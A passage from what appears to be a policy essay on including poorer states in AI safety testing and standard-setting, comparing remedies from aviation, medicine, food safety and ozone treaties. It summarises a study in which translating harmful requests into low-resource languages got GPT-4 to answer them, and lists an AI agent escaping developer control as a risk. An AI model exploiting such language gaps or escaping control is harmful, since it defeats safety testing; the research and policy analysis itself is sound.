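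The leading open-weight developers are in countries such as China, the United States and France. A rule requiring tests before a model is published would have to bind those companies. Malawi's joining the body that writes the rule would not help anyone recall a model's files once they were public.

Misuse can start in any country with an internet connection. The United Nations panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. A country that bans the apps that make such images can do little about a server in a country that allows them. The argument for wider coverage is most convincing here, but it supports police training and cooperation between prosecutors more than it supports giving low-capacity states a vote on test methods, because criminals don't apply for certificates.

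### Can a few states protect everyone?

Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13, according to figures that the United Nations panel cites. If the two leading countries made sure that their companies' models were safe before release, people in Malawi would benefit even if their government did nothing.

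Poorer countries could also use supervision that richer ones have paid for. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the results they want, such as a maximum error rate for face recognition, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI developers would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete on price and develop their own testing tools. A regulator could hold licences in several countries, so a developer could satisfy several governments with one set of checks. A less wealthy country could "free ride" by licensing regulators that richer countries had already vetted, and could change its mind later. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI company that such a market would regulate.

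A bureau without a laboratory already gets this benefit from solar lantern tests, with the same dependence on the people who do the checking. Hadfield and Clark warn that governments may not spend enough on supervising private regulators. One of their examples is the American aviation authority's inadequate oversight of Boeing before two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines were flying the planes, and the crashes killed 346 people.

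Countries that rely on a foreign regulator thus suffer from its mistakes, but they can still act on them. China and Indonesia grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did. They did not need to re-examine the design to see that two nearly new aircraft had crashed within five months.

### The best effort and the weakest member

Whether a few states can protect everyone depends on the risk. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, imagined a round island where each resident builds the sea wall along one stretch of the coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the resident who builds least determines how safe everyone is. Hirshleifer contrasted this with missile batteries defending a city against a single missile, where one hit is enough and the city's safety depends only on the best shot.

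AI risks include both kinds, and some that fit neither:

| Risk | What protection depends on | States that matter most |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model helps somebody make a biological weapon | The best single effort: one thorough test, and a fix that reaches all users | The developer's home state |
| A company publishes an open-weight model with a dangerous ability | The weakest member of a small group | States with leading open-weight developers |
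| An advanced AI agent escapes its developer's control | The weakest member of a small group | States with frontier developers |
| A server hosts an app for fraud or sexual deepfakes | The weakest member of a very large group | Any state where somebody can rent a server |
| A chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic | Each country's own effort | The state where people use it |

For most of the catastrophic risks, the weakest member is the state that supervises its frontier developers worst, not a poor country. Bad supervision there endangers everyone, however good the rules are elsewhere. A safety agreement would leave out far more of this risk by excluding China than by excluding Malawi.

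If training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough for a small company or a criminal group, the small groups in the table will grow and include more low-capacity states. The United Nations panel expects the opposite for the most capable models, which it thinks may take coalitions of countries to develop.

Hirshleifer also found that people tend to shirk less when the weakest contribution counts, because each can see that skimping lowers everyone's protection, including their own. With a best-shot good, everyone is tempted to leave the job to somebody else. A low-capacity state may have every reason to build its stretch of the wall and still lack the money. Richer neighbours who want protection would then do well to pay for it.

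### What foreign tests miss

A country that relies on safety tests done elsewhere also relies on the testers' choice of what to test. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when particular institutions use it on particular people. AI safety institutes mostly study model risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm when it is deployed. Orembo's examples of deployment risks are credit scoring that shuts out informal workers, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, and automated welfare decisions with no right of appeal.

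Medical translation is another example. According to Orembo, the UN's scientific panel reported that machine translation had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" and mixed up categories of disease. A mistake like this could kill a patient, but a test for bioweapons knowledge would not find it.

The distinction is not always sharp. A translation error is a fault in the model, and a laboratory abroad could find it by hiring people who speak the language. But the exclusion of informal workers depends on which records a country's lenders keep and whether rejected applicants can complain. Our Nairobi company could sell a product that treats Portuguese borrowers fairly and Kenyan street traders badly, and the European bank's supervisor would have no reason to notice.

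Orembo's criticism also applies less to the EU AI Act than to the safety institutes. The Act's high-risk rules cover the kind of harm Orembo describes, but they protect people in the EU. Orembo adds that such rules assume working courts, data protection authorities with real powers and a press that exposes failures. A published risk report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit in Germany, but in a country without these institutions it may have no consequences.

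The benefits of AI also depend on the surrounding services. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The United Nations panel attributes the good results partly to an existing network of clinics that treated the patients the software flagged. A test of the software alone would give little evidence of how many people would keep their sight in a district without such clinics.

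Most of these gaps hurt only the excluded country, but gaps in language testing can also hurt the countries that wrote the rules. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. For 79 per cent of the requests, at least one of the translations got a harmful answer from GPT-4, compared with about 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the 2026 tests in ten languages found much smaller differences. Still, if safety testers leave out Zulu, someone in London or Chicago who doesn't speak it could exploit any weakness there with a free translation tool.

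Some governments also worry more about having too little AI than about dangerous AI. *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* (LaForge, 2024) contrasts rich countries' fear of misuse with poorer countries' fear of "missed use", the loss of benefits in farming, health and education. Rules that suit the EU, such as model licences or heavy reporting duties, could hold back start-ups in Nairobi. Weaker rules could be the better choice for such a country, as long as the danger stays within its borders.

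### When does a standards club have the right to make rules?

Even if the safety institutes of a dozen mostly rich countries wrote the world's tests for frontier AI and the tests worked, Ghana might still object that nobody had consulted it.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, offer a way to judge this objection. They call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule. It must be morally justified in making rules and seeking compliance, and the people under those rules must have reasons to respect them that go beyond self-interest or fear. They think global democracy is out of reach for now and do not require that every state have a vote. Their standard has these parts:

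- **Consent.** Democratic states continue to accept the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability.** It does not persist in violating basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit.** It does more good than any feasible alternative would.
- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct matches its own procedures and declared goals.
- **Openness to scrutiny.** It gives outsiders reliable information with which to judge it, and they can challenge its goals and the terms on which it answers for itself.

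The club would easily meet the human rights standard. It would probably also meet the comparative benefit standard, at least for frontier models, because few other bodies have the staff or access to test them. Its members would have agreed to it, but Ghana, which is also a democracy, would not have consented.

How much Ghana's missing consent matters depends on what the club does with its tests. If it publishes them and lets other governments use or ignore them, it hardly governs Ghana. If its members refuse AI products from states that do not comply, as the International AI Organization's members would, then Ghanaian firms are harmed by rules that their government did not accept. Joining under that threat would not settle the matter because, as Buchanan and Keohane point out, a weak state's consent may not be truly voluntary when stronger states can make refusal too damaging.

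A club that excludes low-capacity states is most likely to fail on integrity and openness. If it promised safe AI for all humanity but tested mainly in English, it would not meet its stated goal. Safety institutes often depend on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, so outsiders may be unable to check what the testers saw or how they reached a verdict. Publishing more of the evidence, rather than adding members, would solve that problem.

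These criteria mix two sources of legitimacy that political scientists, following Fritz Scharpf, often separate. Rules can be legitimate because the people they affect had a fair say, or because they work well for those people. Either can exist without the other. Malawian families benefit from a lantern standard even if no Malawian helped to write it, and the UN's Global Dialogue gives every government a voice but writes no standards. Good results may be enough for a technical question, such as how many lanterns to test. They are less satisfying for deciding how much risk a society should accept, since people can reasonably want to decide that for themselves even if experts would decide it better.

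### Small groups and large ones

The policy paper *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could write frontier standards. It rates each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how legitimate others would find it, and how much expertise it has.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
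|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rich countries and the EU, which signed a declaration on AI safety in Seoul in 2024 | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, the international AI standards committee | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

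The ratings are judgements, not measurements. Legitimacy here means roughly that many parties take part and the relevant countries endorse the result. SC 42 scores badly on speed because standards bodies normally revise a text only every five years. It scores badly on expertise because its members are general standards organisations, which depend on outside specialists, often from industry. The paper suggests that safety institutes could advise these organisations. It also notes that ISO and IEC fund themselves partly by selling their standards, so a poor regulator must pay to read them even if the committee that wrote them was inclusive.

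The paper's proposed division of work is odd in places. It gives interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to the group with the least expertise, although few people outside the developers can look inside closed models. It gives safety thresholds to the small club, although they depend heavily on values. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about ISO's technical report on bias in AI, which treats discrimination as a matter of statistical measures although courts and legislators have argued about its meaning for decades. The reverse seems more sensible, with specialists developing the tests and each government deciding what score is good enough. A low-capacity state could make that decision without a laboratory, though it would need someone who understood what the score meant.

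Expertise and inclusion also conflict less than the table implies. The UN's scientific panel includes researchers from Ethiopia, Uganda, Burkina Faso and Cabo Verde. It assesses evidence and does not write standards, but it shows that a body can recruit experts from poorer countries by selecting individuals instead of waiting for governments to send them.

The main reason to start with a small group, as the FATF did, is speed. A few like-minded governments can agree on a test within months and improve it as models change. According to Chesterman, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who studies how international norms on new weapons emerged, accepts that small informal groups may have to settle norms first, even if this leaves global governance more fragmented. The paper on safety institutes suggests that a small group could later submit its standards to SC 42, which would turn them into international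 standards.

Yet the FATF's growth is also a warning, since most countries now face penalties under standards they did not help write. The first members of an AI club would choose the risks, languages and thresholds, and later members would find it hard to change these once companies had spent money complying. Starting small is easier to defend if the founders say in advance when others can join and which parts of the text newcomers can change. For tests of catastrophic risks, a delay of several years would probably do more harm than a narrow membership. Rules on credit scoring or translation don't need the same haste, because the harms are local and the absent countries know things the founders don't.

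### Have excluded states gone elsewhere?

China launched an alternative in July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The founders included Russia, Brazil and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon were among them. Within a month the number of countries had risen to 38, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

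President Xi Jinping described the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). For a ministry with no AI specialists, those places may be more useful than a vote on European standards.

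Pakistan's behaviour fits the theory that exclusion drives countries to rival forums. Pakistan signed the agreement in Shanghai less than two weeks after its delegate complained in Geneva about who writes the safety standards. But it has been a close partner of China for decades and would probably have joined anyway. Brazil already sat on SC 42, so lack of access to standard-setting cannot fully explain its decision to join. Countries may also join for investment or training, or to please Beijing, and a list of signatories does not show which motive mattered.

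Joining WAICO has not meant rejecting other countries' safety rules. Pakistan went on to support calls at the UN in September to pace frontier AI. The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that WAICO was a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. WAICO has so far offered more cooperation and training than tests or certificates. China had ratified the agreement by November, and its Foreign Ministry named capacity building in the Global South as a priority, according to Mchunu's (2026) blog post about a ministry briefing, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*.

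Many countries without a say in the rules have copied them. LaForge reports that only 7 per cent of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023 came from Latin America and Africa. He also reports that lawmakers around the world often take the EU, China or the United States as a model. Kenya and Nigeria, for example, are drafting strict duties. This is some evidence against the claim that excluded countries reject the rules, though a government can copy a law and then not enforce it.

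Low-cost Chinese open-weight models may spread Chinese rules more effectively than any organisation. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that worldwide use of these models could entrench Chinese standards. They write from the viewpoint of American security and trade, and they concede that China's diplomacy may be more symbolic than substantive. Their concern about the models is reasonable, because Chinese safety tests give considerable weight to political content. A school system in Ethiopia that adopted such a model could receive answers that avoid subjects sensitive in Beijing, and it would need its own testers to identify those subjects.

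The United States may now force a choice that most of these countries have avoided. In August 2026, according to Stanciuc, Washington was drafting a letter telling 35 countries that they could not belong to both the American and Chinese camps. A government that needs both American chips and places in Chinese training programs would have to give up one of them. This could split AI governance more deeply than exclusion from standards committees has so far, because countries that now take part in both camps' forums would have to leave one.

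## Which remedies have kept low-capacity states inside testing regimes?

Training, such as the 5,000 places China has promised to developing countries, is among the oldest remedies for a weak regulator. International bodies in food safety, aviation and medicine have also tried laboratory funding, regional bodies that share inspectors, reliance on a stronger regulator's work, extra time to comply, and paid travel to the meetings where experts write the rules. Their results are hard to compare because the people who run such programmes tend to count courses and flights and seldom check what changed afterwards.

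### Aid for laboratories and regulators

The TBT Agreement obliges governments to give technical assistance on request but does not set the terms, and much of the aid comes through voluntary programmes as a result. One of these, the Standards and Trade Development Facility, is a partnership hosted by the World Trade Organization that helps developing countries meet foreign rules on food, animal health and plant health. It pays up to about $50,000 to design a project and up to about $1 million to carry it out, and the recipient contributes a share. A full project grant would cover the compliance costs of only two average firms in the World Bank survey that produced the $425,000 estimate. A grant helps more firms when it pays for something that many exporters can use.

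Importing countries often have no pesticide limit for a fruit that their own farmers do not grow, and officials may then reject a shipment over a tiny trace. In a South-East Asian project supported by the facility, scientists in countries including Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam ran trials on tropical fruit, and Codex used their data to set limits for crops such as dragon fruit. Every exporter of the fruit benefited. But these countries already had laboratories and trained chemists, which a low-capacity state would need first. A similar AI grant might pay a team in Nairobi to write a safety test in Kiswahili that foreign institutes then add to their own tests.

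Aviation offers a less encouraging example. In 2008 ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, began a plan to help African governments supervise their airlines better, and its internal oversight office evaluated the plan in 2022. ICAO's *Outcomes of the 2022 OIO evaluation of the AFI Plan programme* lists the findings:

- Many states still needed technical help, and serious safety concerns occasionally came back.
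- The plan assessed states against ICAO's audit questions without enough hands-on help to fix the faults.
- Its targets took no account of what the states, or ICAO itself, could manage.
- It was short of money and also used the money it had inefficiently.
- Monitoring and record-keeping were so poor that the evaluators found it difficult to judge the plan's effect.

In a paper for the plan's steering committee, ICAO (2025) reports that it has completed most of the recommended changes to how it runs the plan, including better use of funds, but still lacks a formal way to raise money from more donors. The paper describes documents and procedures, and gives no figures on whether any country now supervises its airlines better. An AI programme could easily make the same mistake by sending consultants to grade a ministry's "readiness" and leaving before anyone there had tested a system.

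### What the UN has raised for AI

In July 2025 the UN secretary-general proposed a Global Fund for AI, with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would give the least prepared countries a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). In 2024, 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy, compared with 59 per cent of all UN members.

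The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund divided its money equally among them over four years, each would get roughly $3 million to $8 million a year. The average AI safety institute has a budget of about $10 million for evaluation alone, and these countries would also have to pay for computers, data and training from their share. The proposed minimum doesn't list testing as a separate item, so a country could receive its full share and still be unable to test an imported chatbot.

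The proposal borrows ideas from global health. Technology companies might donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of their transactions, much as a charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. The fund might also pay countries as they reach agreed targets, like the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002. Targets for AI would need to be chosen carefully, because a government can quickly publish a strategy that it is unable to carry out, as many did with laws against money laundering.

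Little of this money exists so far:

| Plan | Amount | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| African AI fund | $60 billion | A summit resolved in early 2025 to set it up |
| Global Fund for AI | Target of $3 billion | Still a proposal in November 2026 |
| UN Digital Cooperation Fund, for all digital work | $8.6 million | Donors had committed this by March 2026 |

According to the UN proposal, several recent announcements named no clear source of money, and 48 vulnerable states outside Africa might get nothing from the new funds. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for the fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February. In the speech, which the United Nations published, he said $3 billion was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He was still promoting the fund as a proposal at a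 summit on AI safety in Barbados in November, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the promises governments made in 2024, marks as completed a milestone that called for the secretary-general to submit a report on options for AI financing.

The Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN trust fund, has received $8.6 million in commitments since 2023, according to its *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Commitments are donors' promises, so actual spending may be lower. The total is less than 0.3 per cent of the Global Fund's target, and it covers work ranging from open-source software to cooperation among mayors. The Digital Cooperation Fund's AI project mainly kept experts and governments engaged while they negotiated the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue.

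The outlook for new funding is poor. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) describes record unpaid contributions to the UN and a sharp fall in development aid. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). A fund for training and computers would not control AI, but the United States may still see it as such a scheme.

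Some supporters try to persuade donors that safety work is also good for development. In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) point to the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced power. They blame the failure on neglect of local risks, and contrast that neglect with the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of teaching safety as part of wider technical help. They also cite a 2022 ransomware attack that cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP. The attack shows how expensive weak digital security can be, but donors can't use it to estimate how much an AI testing laboratory would save.

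### Regional bodies that share inspectors

A country with a dozen airliners can't keep a full team of specialist inspectors busy, but it can share one with its neighbours. Africa has several regional safety oversight organisations for this purpose. The East African Community's agency drafts common regulations and helps national authorities share inspectors. Each national authority still certifies its own airlines and remains responsible for overseeing them.

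Membership in a regional safety body has not kept states off the EU's Air Safety List. Tanzania belongs to the same East African agency as Kenya and Rwanda, but it is the only one of the three whose airlines the EU banned as a group. Liberia and Sierra Leone share a similar body with Ghana and Nigeria, but have been on the list since 2006. These countries might have done worse alone, and the regional bodies have never been properly tested, since ICAO's evaluators found the planned support for them inadequate. The bodies also depend heavily on contributions from governments that are short of money.

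The shared accreditation bodies in western and southern Africa have done better, and several low-income countries have gained international recognition through them. One likely reason is that SOAC and SADCAS decide whether a laboratory is competent, while the aviation bodies mostly advise, so a weak national authority can still undermine oversight. Governments may also be more willing to hand over decisions about laboratories than about the national airline. Laboratories pay for accreditation, which gives the shared body some income.

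Researchers have proposed a safety institute for the African Union, which could test imported models for all 55 member states. The aviation record suggests asking early what the institute's findings would require governments to do. If the institute found a dangerous fault in a hiring tool, it could publish the finding, but each country would need a law and an official to stop its employers from using the tool.

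Governments seem readiest to share computing power. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of GPUs, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). These pools would help universities and charities more than ministries, which can usually rent GPUs. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued at the General Assembly in September that every region should also be able to scrutinise the AI systems it uses.

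In Eswatini, a country of just over a million people, the national standards authority and the Kenyan research organisation AICE Africa launched a centre for AI safety and standards in Mbabane on 27 October 2026. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026) describes a proposed laboratory that would test AI systems against international standards while taking account of African languages, data and infrastructure. The centre will first modernise the standards authority's own work, then train auditors and regulators, and later expand to regional cooperation. It may offer certification once it has accreditation, qualified staff and validated test methods.

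SADCAS, which already serves Eswatini, could provide the accreditation if it extended its work to AI. Our Nairobi company might then buy an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in Mbabane to reassure its European bank. The centre still could not approve the company's face-recognition product under the EU AI Act, which would also require an agreement between the EU and Eswatini.

The Global South AI Safety Research Network shares expertise among research groups instead of governments. Speakers at its launch in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and the Brazilian institute ITS Rio. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, expects that many developing countries will not soon have their own safety institutes, and argues that civil society groups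 can fill part of the gap because they see how people use AI systems.

Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists five first-year projects: tests in several languages, a classification of gender-related harms, guidelines for buying AI, better evaluation methods, and a study of whether AI tools help health workers. The purchasing guidelines may matter most to a government with no testers, because a ministry can refuse to pay for a system even if it has no power to ban one. The network has no authority over any product. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Madras centre, noted that several such networks were starting at the same time and asked them to coordinate. If they don't, they could compete for the same few specialists and donors.

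### Relying on someone else's assessment

Medicine has the most experience with regulatory reliance, partly because most national medicines regulators are weak by the World Health Organization's measure. WHO has assessed medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria since 2001, and publishes a list of those that meet its standards. A manufacturer that wants to sell a listed medicine in Malawi, for example, can let WHO share its confidential assessment and inspection reports with the Malawian regulator. The regulator doesn't repeat the laboratory work and aims to decide within 90 days, but it can still refuse the medicine.

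The Democratic Republic of Congo has very little capacity and has failed to satisfy the EU's aviation experts for 20 years, but it was able to register a new drug for sleeping sickness by relying on a European assessment. The disease occurs in parts of Africa, and the country has had most of the cases. A non-profit research group and a French drug company tested the drug, fexinidazole, on patients there and in the Central African Republic. The European Medicines Agency assessed the results under a procedure for medicines intended for use outside the EU and gave a favourable opinion in November 2018. The Congolese authorities registered the drug the following month.

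Reliance worked well here because the trial tested the drug on the kind of patients who would take it. European assessors provided the expertise to evaluate a trial run in Congolese hospitals. A regulator relying on a trial of European patients would have had to ask whether the result held for people with different diets, other infections and fewer nurses.

Officials in any country can read the joint test reports that AI safety institutes publish, but these are much less detailed than WHO's files on a medicine. The institutes often share what they learn about unreleased models only with the developer. In a closer equivalent to the WHO arrangement, the developer would let the British institute, for example, send its full report in confidence to a regulator in Ghana. The regulator would need staff who could understand the report and keep it secret, but not a laboratory.

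Most of the evidence also comes from testing in the wrong languages. Abhishek Singh, of India's national AI programme, complained at the New Delhi launch that developers and testers evaluate most models mainly in English, although India alone has 22 official languages. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman who reports that her waters have broken. In some African languages the expression translates literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system could miss a medical emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs the African language research hub Masakhane, said Africa has over 2,000 documented languages, of which the hub works on 50.

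Local testing can be modest if it covers only what foreign tests leave out. Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants to buy a chatbot that advises pregnant women. It could rely on a foreign institute's tests of whether the model helps someone build a weapon, and ask midwives to write 300 questions in Chichewa as their patients would phrase them. If the chatbot gives no dangerous answers, the "rule of three" puts the likely upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by 300, or 1 per cent. That limit applies only to similar questions and to the version tested. With 30 questions it would be 10 per cent, far too high for a medical adviser.

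In a briefing before the Barbados summit, the UN's scientific panel stressed the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. Developers could also help. Singh told the New Delhi audience that the leading companies had committed to sharing data on how people use their models and to developing performance tests in more languages. These tests would be more useful to a regulator in Malawi if speakers of those languages wrote the questions and someone other than the developer ran the tests.

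Since foreign test results can go out of date within weeks, an importing government also needs a way to stop using a system. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants buyers to be able to cut off access to a model in an emergency as a condition of sale. A small country may lack the bargaining power to get such a clause from a large developer, but several countries buying together might manage it.

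### Longer deadlines and lighter duties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of giving poorer countries extra time. It committed governments to phase out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Developing countries that used little of them got ten more years than rich ones. From 1991 a fund paid for by richer countries covered much of the cost of switching to other chemicals, and it has since approved billions of dollars. Every UN member joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls.

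The delay did create a loophole. In the 1990s factories elsewhere could still make CFCs legally after production had ended in the United States, and smugglers sold them there. But the most serious later breach resulted from failed enforcement, and a shorter deadline would not have prevented it. In 2018 scientists reported new emissions of a banned CFC, and later research traced a large part of them to eastern China, where the extra time had expired years earlier.

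Extra time worked because it came with money and a fixed end date. The FATF's 2024 concession to the least developed countries gives some of them longer to improve before they can be listed, but it doesn't pay for investigators. A country that gets extra time without funding may not have improved by the deadline.

The EU AI Act does not give poorer countries longer deadlines. Its postponed dates and simpler forms apply to any company that qualifies, wherever it is based. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked governments for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, including common approaches to testing and support for every country to apply them. If governments agree to negotiate one, poorer countries could ask for terms like those they got in the Montreal Protocol.

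A general exemption for low-capacity states would be risky. An AI company could register in an exempt country to avoid tests, as foreign-based airlines once obtained Kyrgyz certificates. Negotiators could reduce this risk by allowing extra time only for particular duties. Supervising how local employers use hiring software takes trained staff, so a government might reasonably have five or ten years to start. A duty to test the most capable models before release could apply everywhere at once, and it would add little work for most low-capacity states because nobody trains such models there.

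Lighter duties can also lower the value of membership. If an international scheme let Kenya approve AI products with fewer checks than Japan, a European bank would probably trust a Kenyan approval less, and our Nairobi company would still have to pay for a foreign certificate. Kenyans would have weaker protection than Europeans for as long as the exemption lasted. The exemption may still be sensible for a government that has to choose between hiring AI inspectors and hiring nurses.

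### Paid seats in the rooms where rules are written

Codex is the clearest test of whether paying for attendance makes a difference. Its parent organisations set up a trust fund in 2003 to help developing countries take part, and over the next dozen years the fund paid for more than 2,000 people to attend meetings. In 2016 its managers replaced it with a fund that supports multi-year projects inside countries, such as setting up the committee that works out a national position before meetings. The change suggests that the organisers thought paying for travel alone had not achieved enough.

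Attendance can matter when a vote is close. In 2012 Codex adopted limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The EU and China opposed the limits and the United States supported them. The trust fund was paying for delegates to attend Codex meetings at the time, and two or three votes the other way would have changed the result. The vote shows that a delegate from a poor country can be decisive, but not that any country used a paid seat to get a standard it wanted.

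Evidence probably counts for more than votes in most technical committees. The trust fund also helped Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Sudan collect data on mould poisons in sorghum, a staple food there that rich countries had studied much less than wheat or maize. International experts who assess food risks could then use African figures, which delegates could not have obtained just by asking for them in a meeting.

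ISO, which runs the AI standards committee SC 42 jointly with the IEC, trains standards officials from developing countries and sponsors some of their travel. It also allows "twinning", in which an experienced national standards body works alongside a newer one on a committee. Members of SC 42 vote electronically and can send comments by email, so the main expense for a country like Malawi is the time of somebody who understands a 60-page draft on AI risk, which travel sponsorship does not cover.

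The UN's Digital Cooperation Fund is seeking donations so that a limited number of people from developing countries can attend the Global Dialogue in person. According to Guterres, 111 of the countries at the first Dialogue had never before taken part in a discussion on AI, so the need to bring people in is real. But the money would not help anyone follow the standards work in SC 42.

Even programmes for poorer countries can leave some of them out. The steering committee for ICAO's African aviation plan was made up of African states with delegations at ICAO's headquarters in Montreal. States that could not afford a delegation had no seat on the committee that directed their aid. Even without them, the committee was so large that it struggled to make timely decisions.

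### Matching the remedy to the kind of exclusion

Aid and shared regional bodies can help with all four complaints about exclusion, though often only under certain conditions. Each of the other three remedies does not address at least one complaint.

| Remedy | Firms can sell abroad | Government can check imports | Country has a say in the rules | Rules reach its territory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
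| Aid | Yes, if foreign buyers accept the resulting certificates | Yes, after some years | Indirectly, by producing evidence | Yes, if it pays for enforcement |
| Shared regional body | Only if importers recognise it | Yes | Possibly, through joint positions | Yes, if members give it powers |
| Reliance | No | Yes, apart from local languages and uses | No | Partly |
| Longer deadlines | Only if the importing country grants them | No | No | Later, but more states may join |
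| Paid seats | No | No | Yes, if delegates bring evidence | No |

Reliance is the cheapest way to start checking imports, and a government can begin with published results before any treaty or fund exists. It doesn't help exporters, who have to satisfy a regulator abroad. A donor could probably help our Nairobi company more by paying a European notified body's fee than by building a laboratory in Kenya, because the EU is not obliged to accept that laboratory's certificates. A laboratory becomes a better investment once many firms need it or Kenyan officials want to test imports.

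The remedies also work better together. The sleeping sickness drug needed donors to pay for trials, Congolese hospitals to run them, European experts to review the data and a Congolese authority to make the decision. Kenya has parts of the same arrangement for AI, since its safety institute has written test tasks for the international network that foreign institutes can run. But Kenya is still drafting the law that would require AI providers to act on the results.
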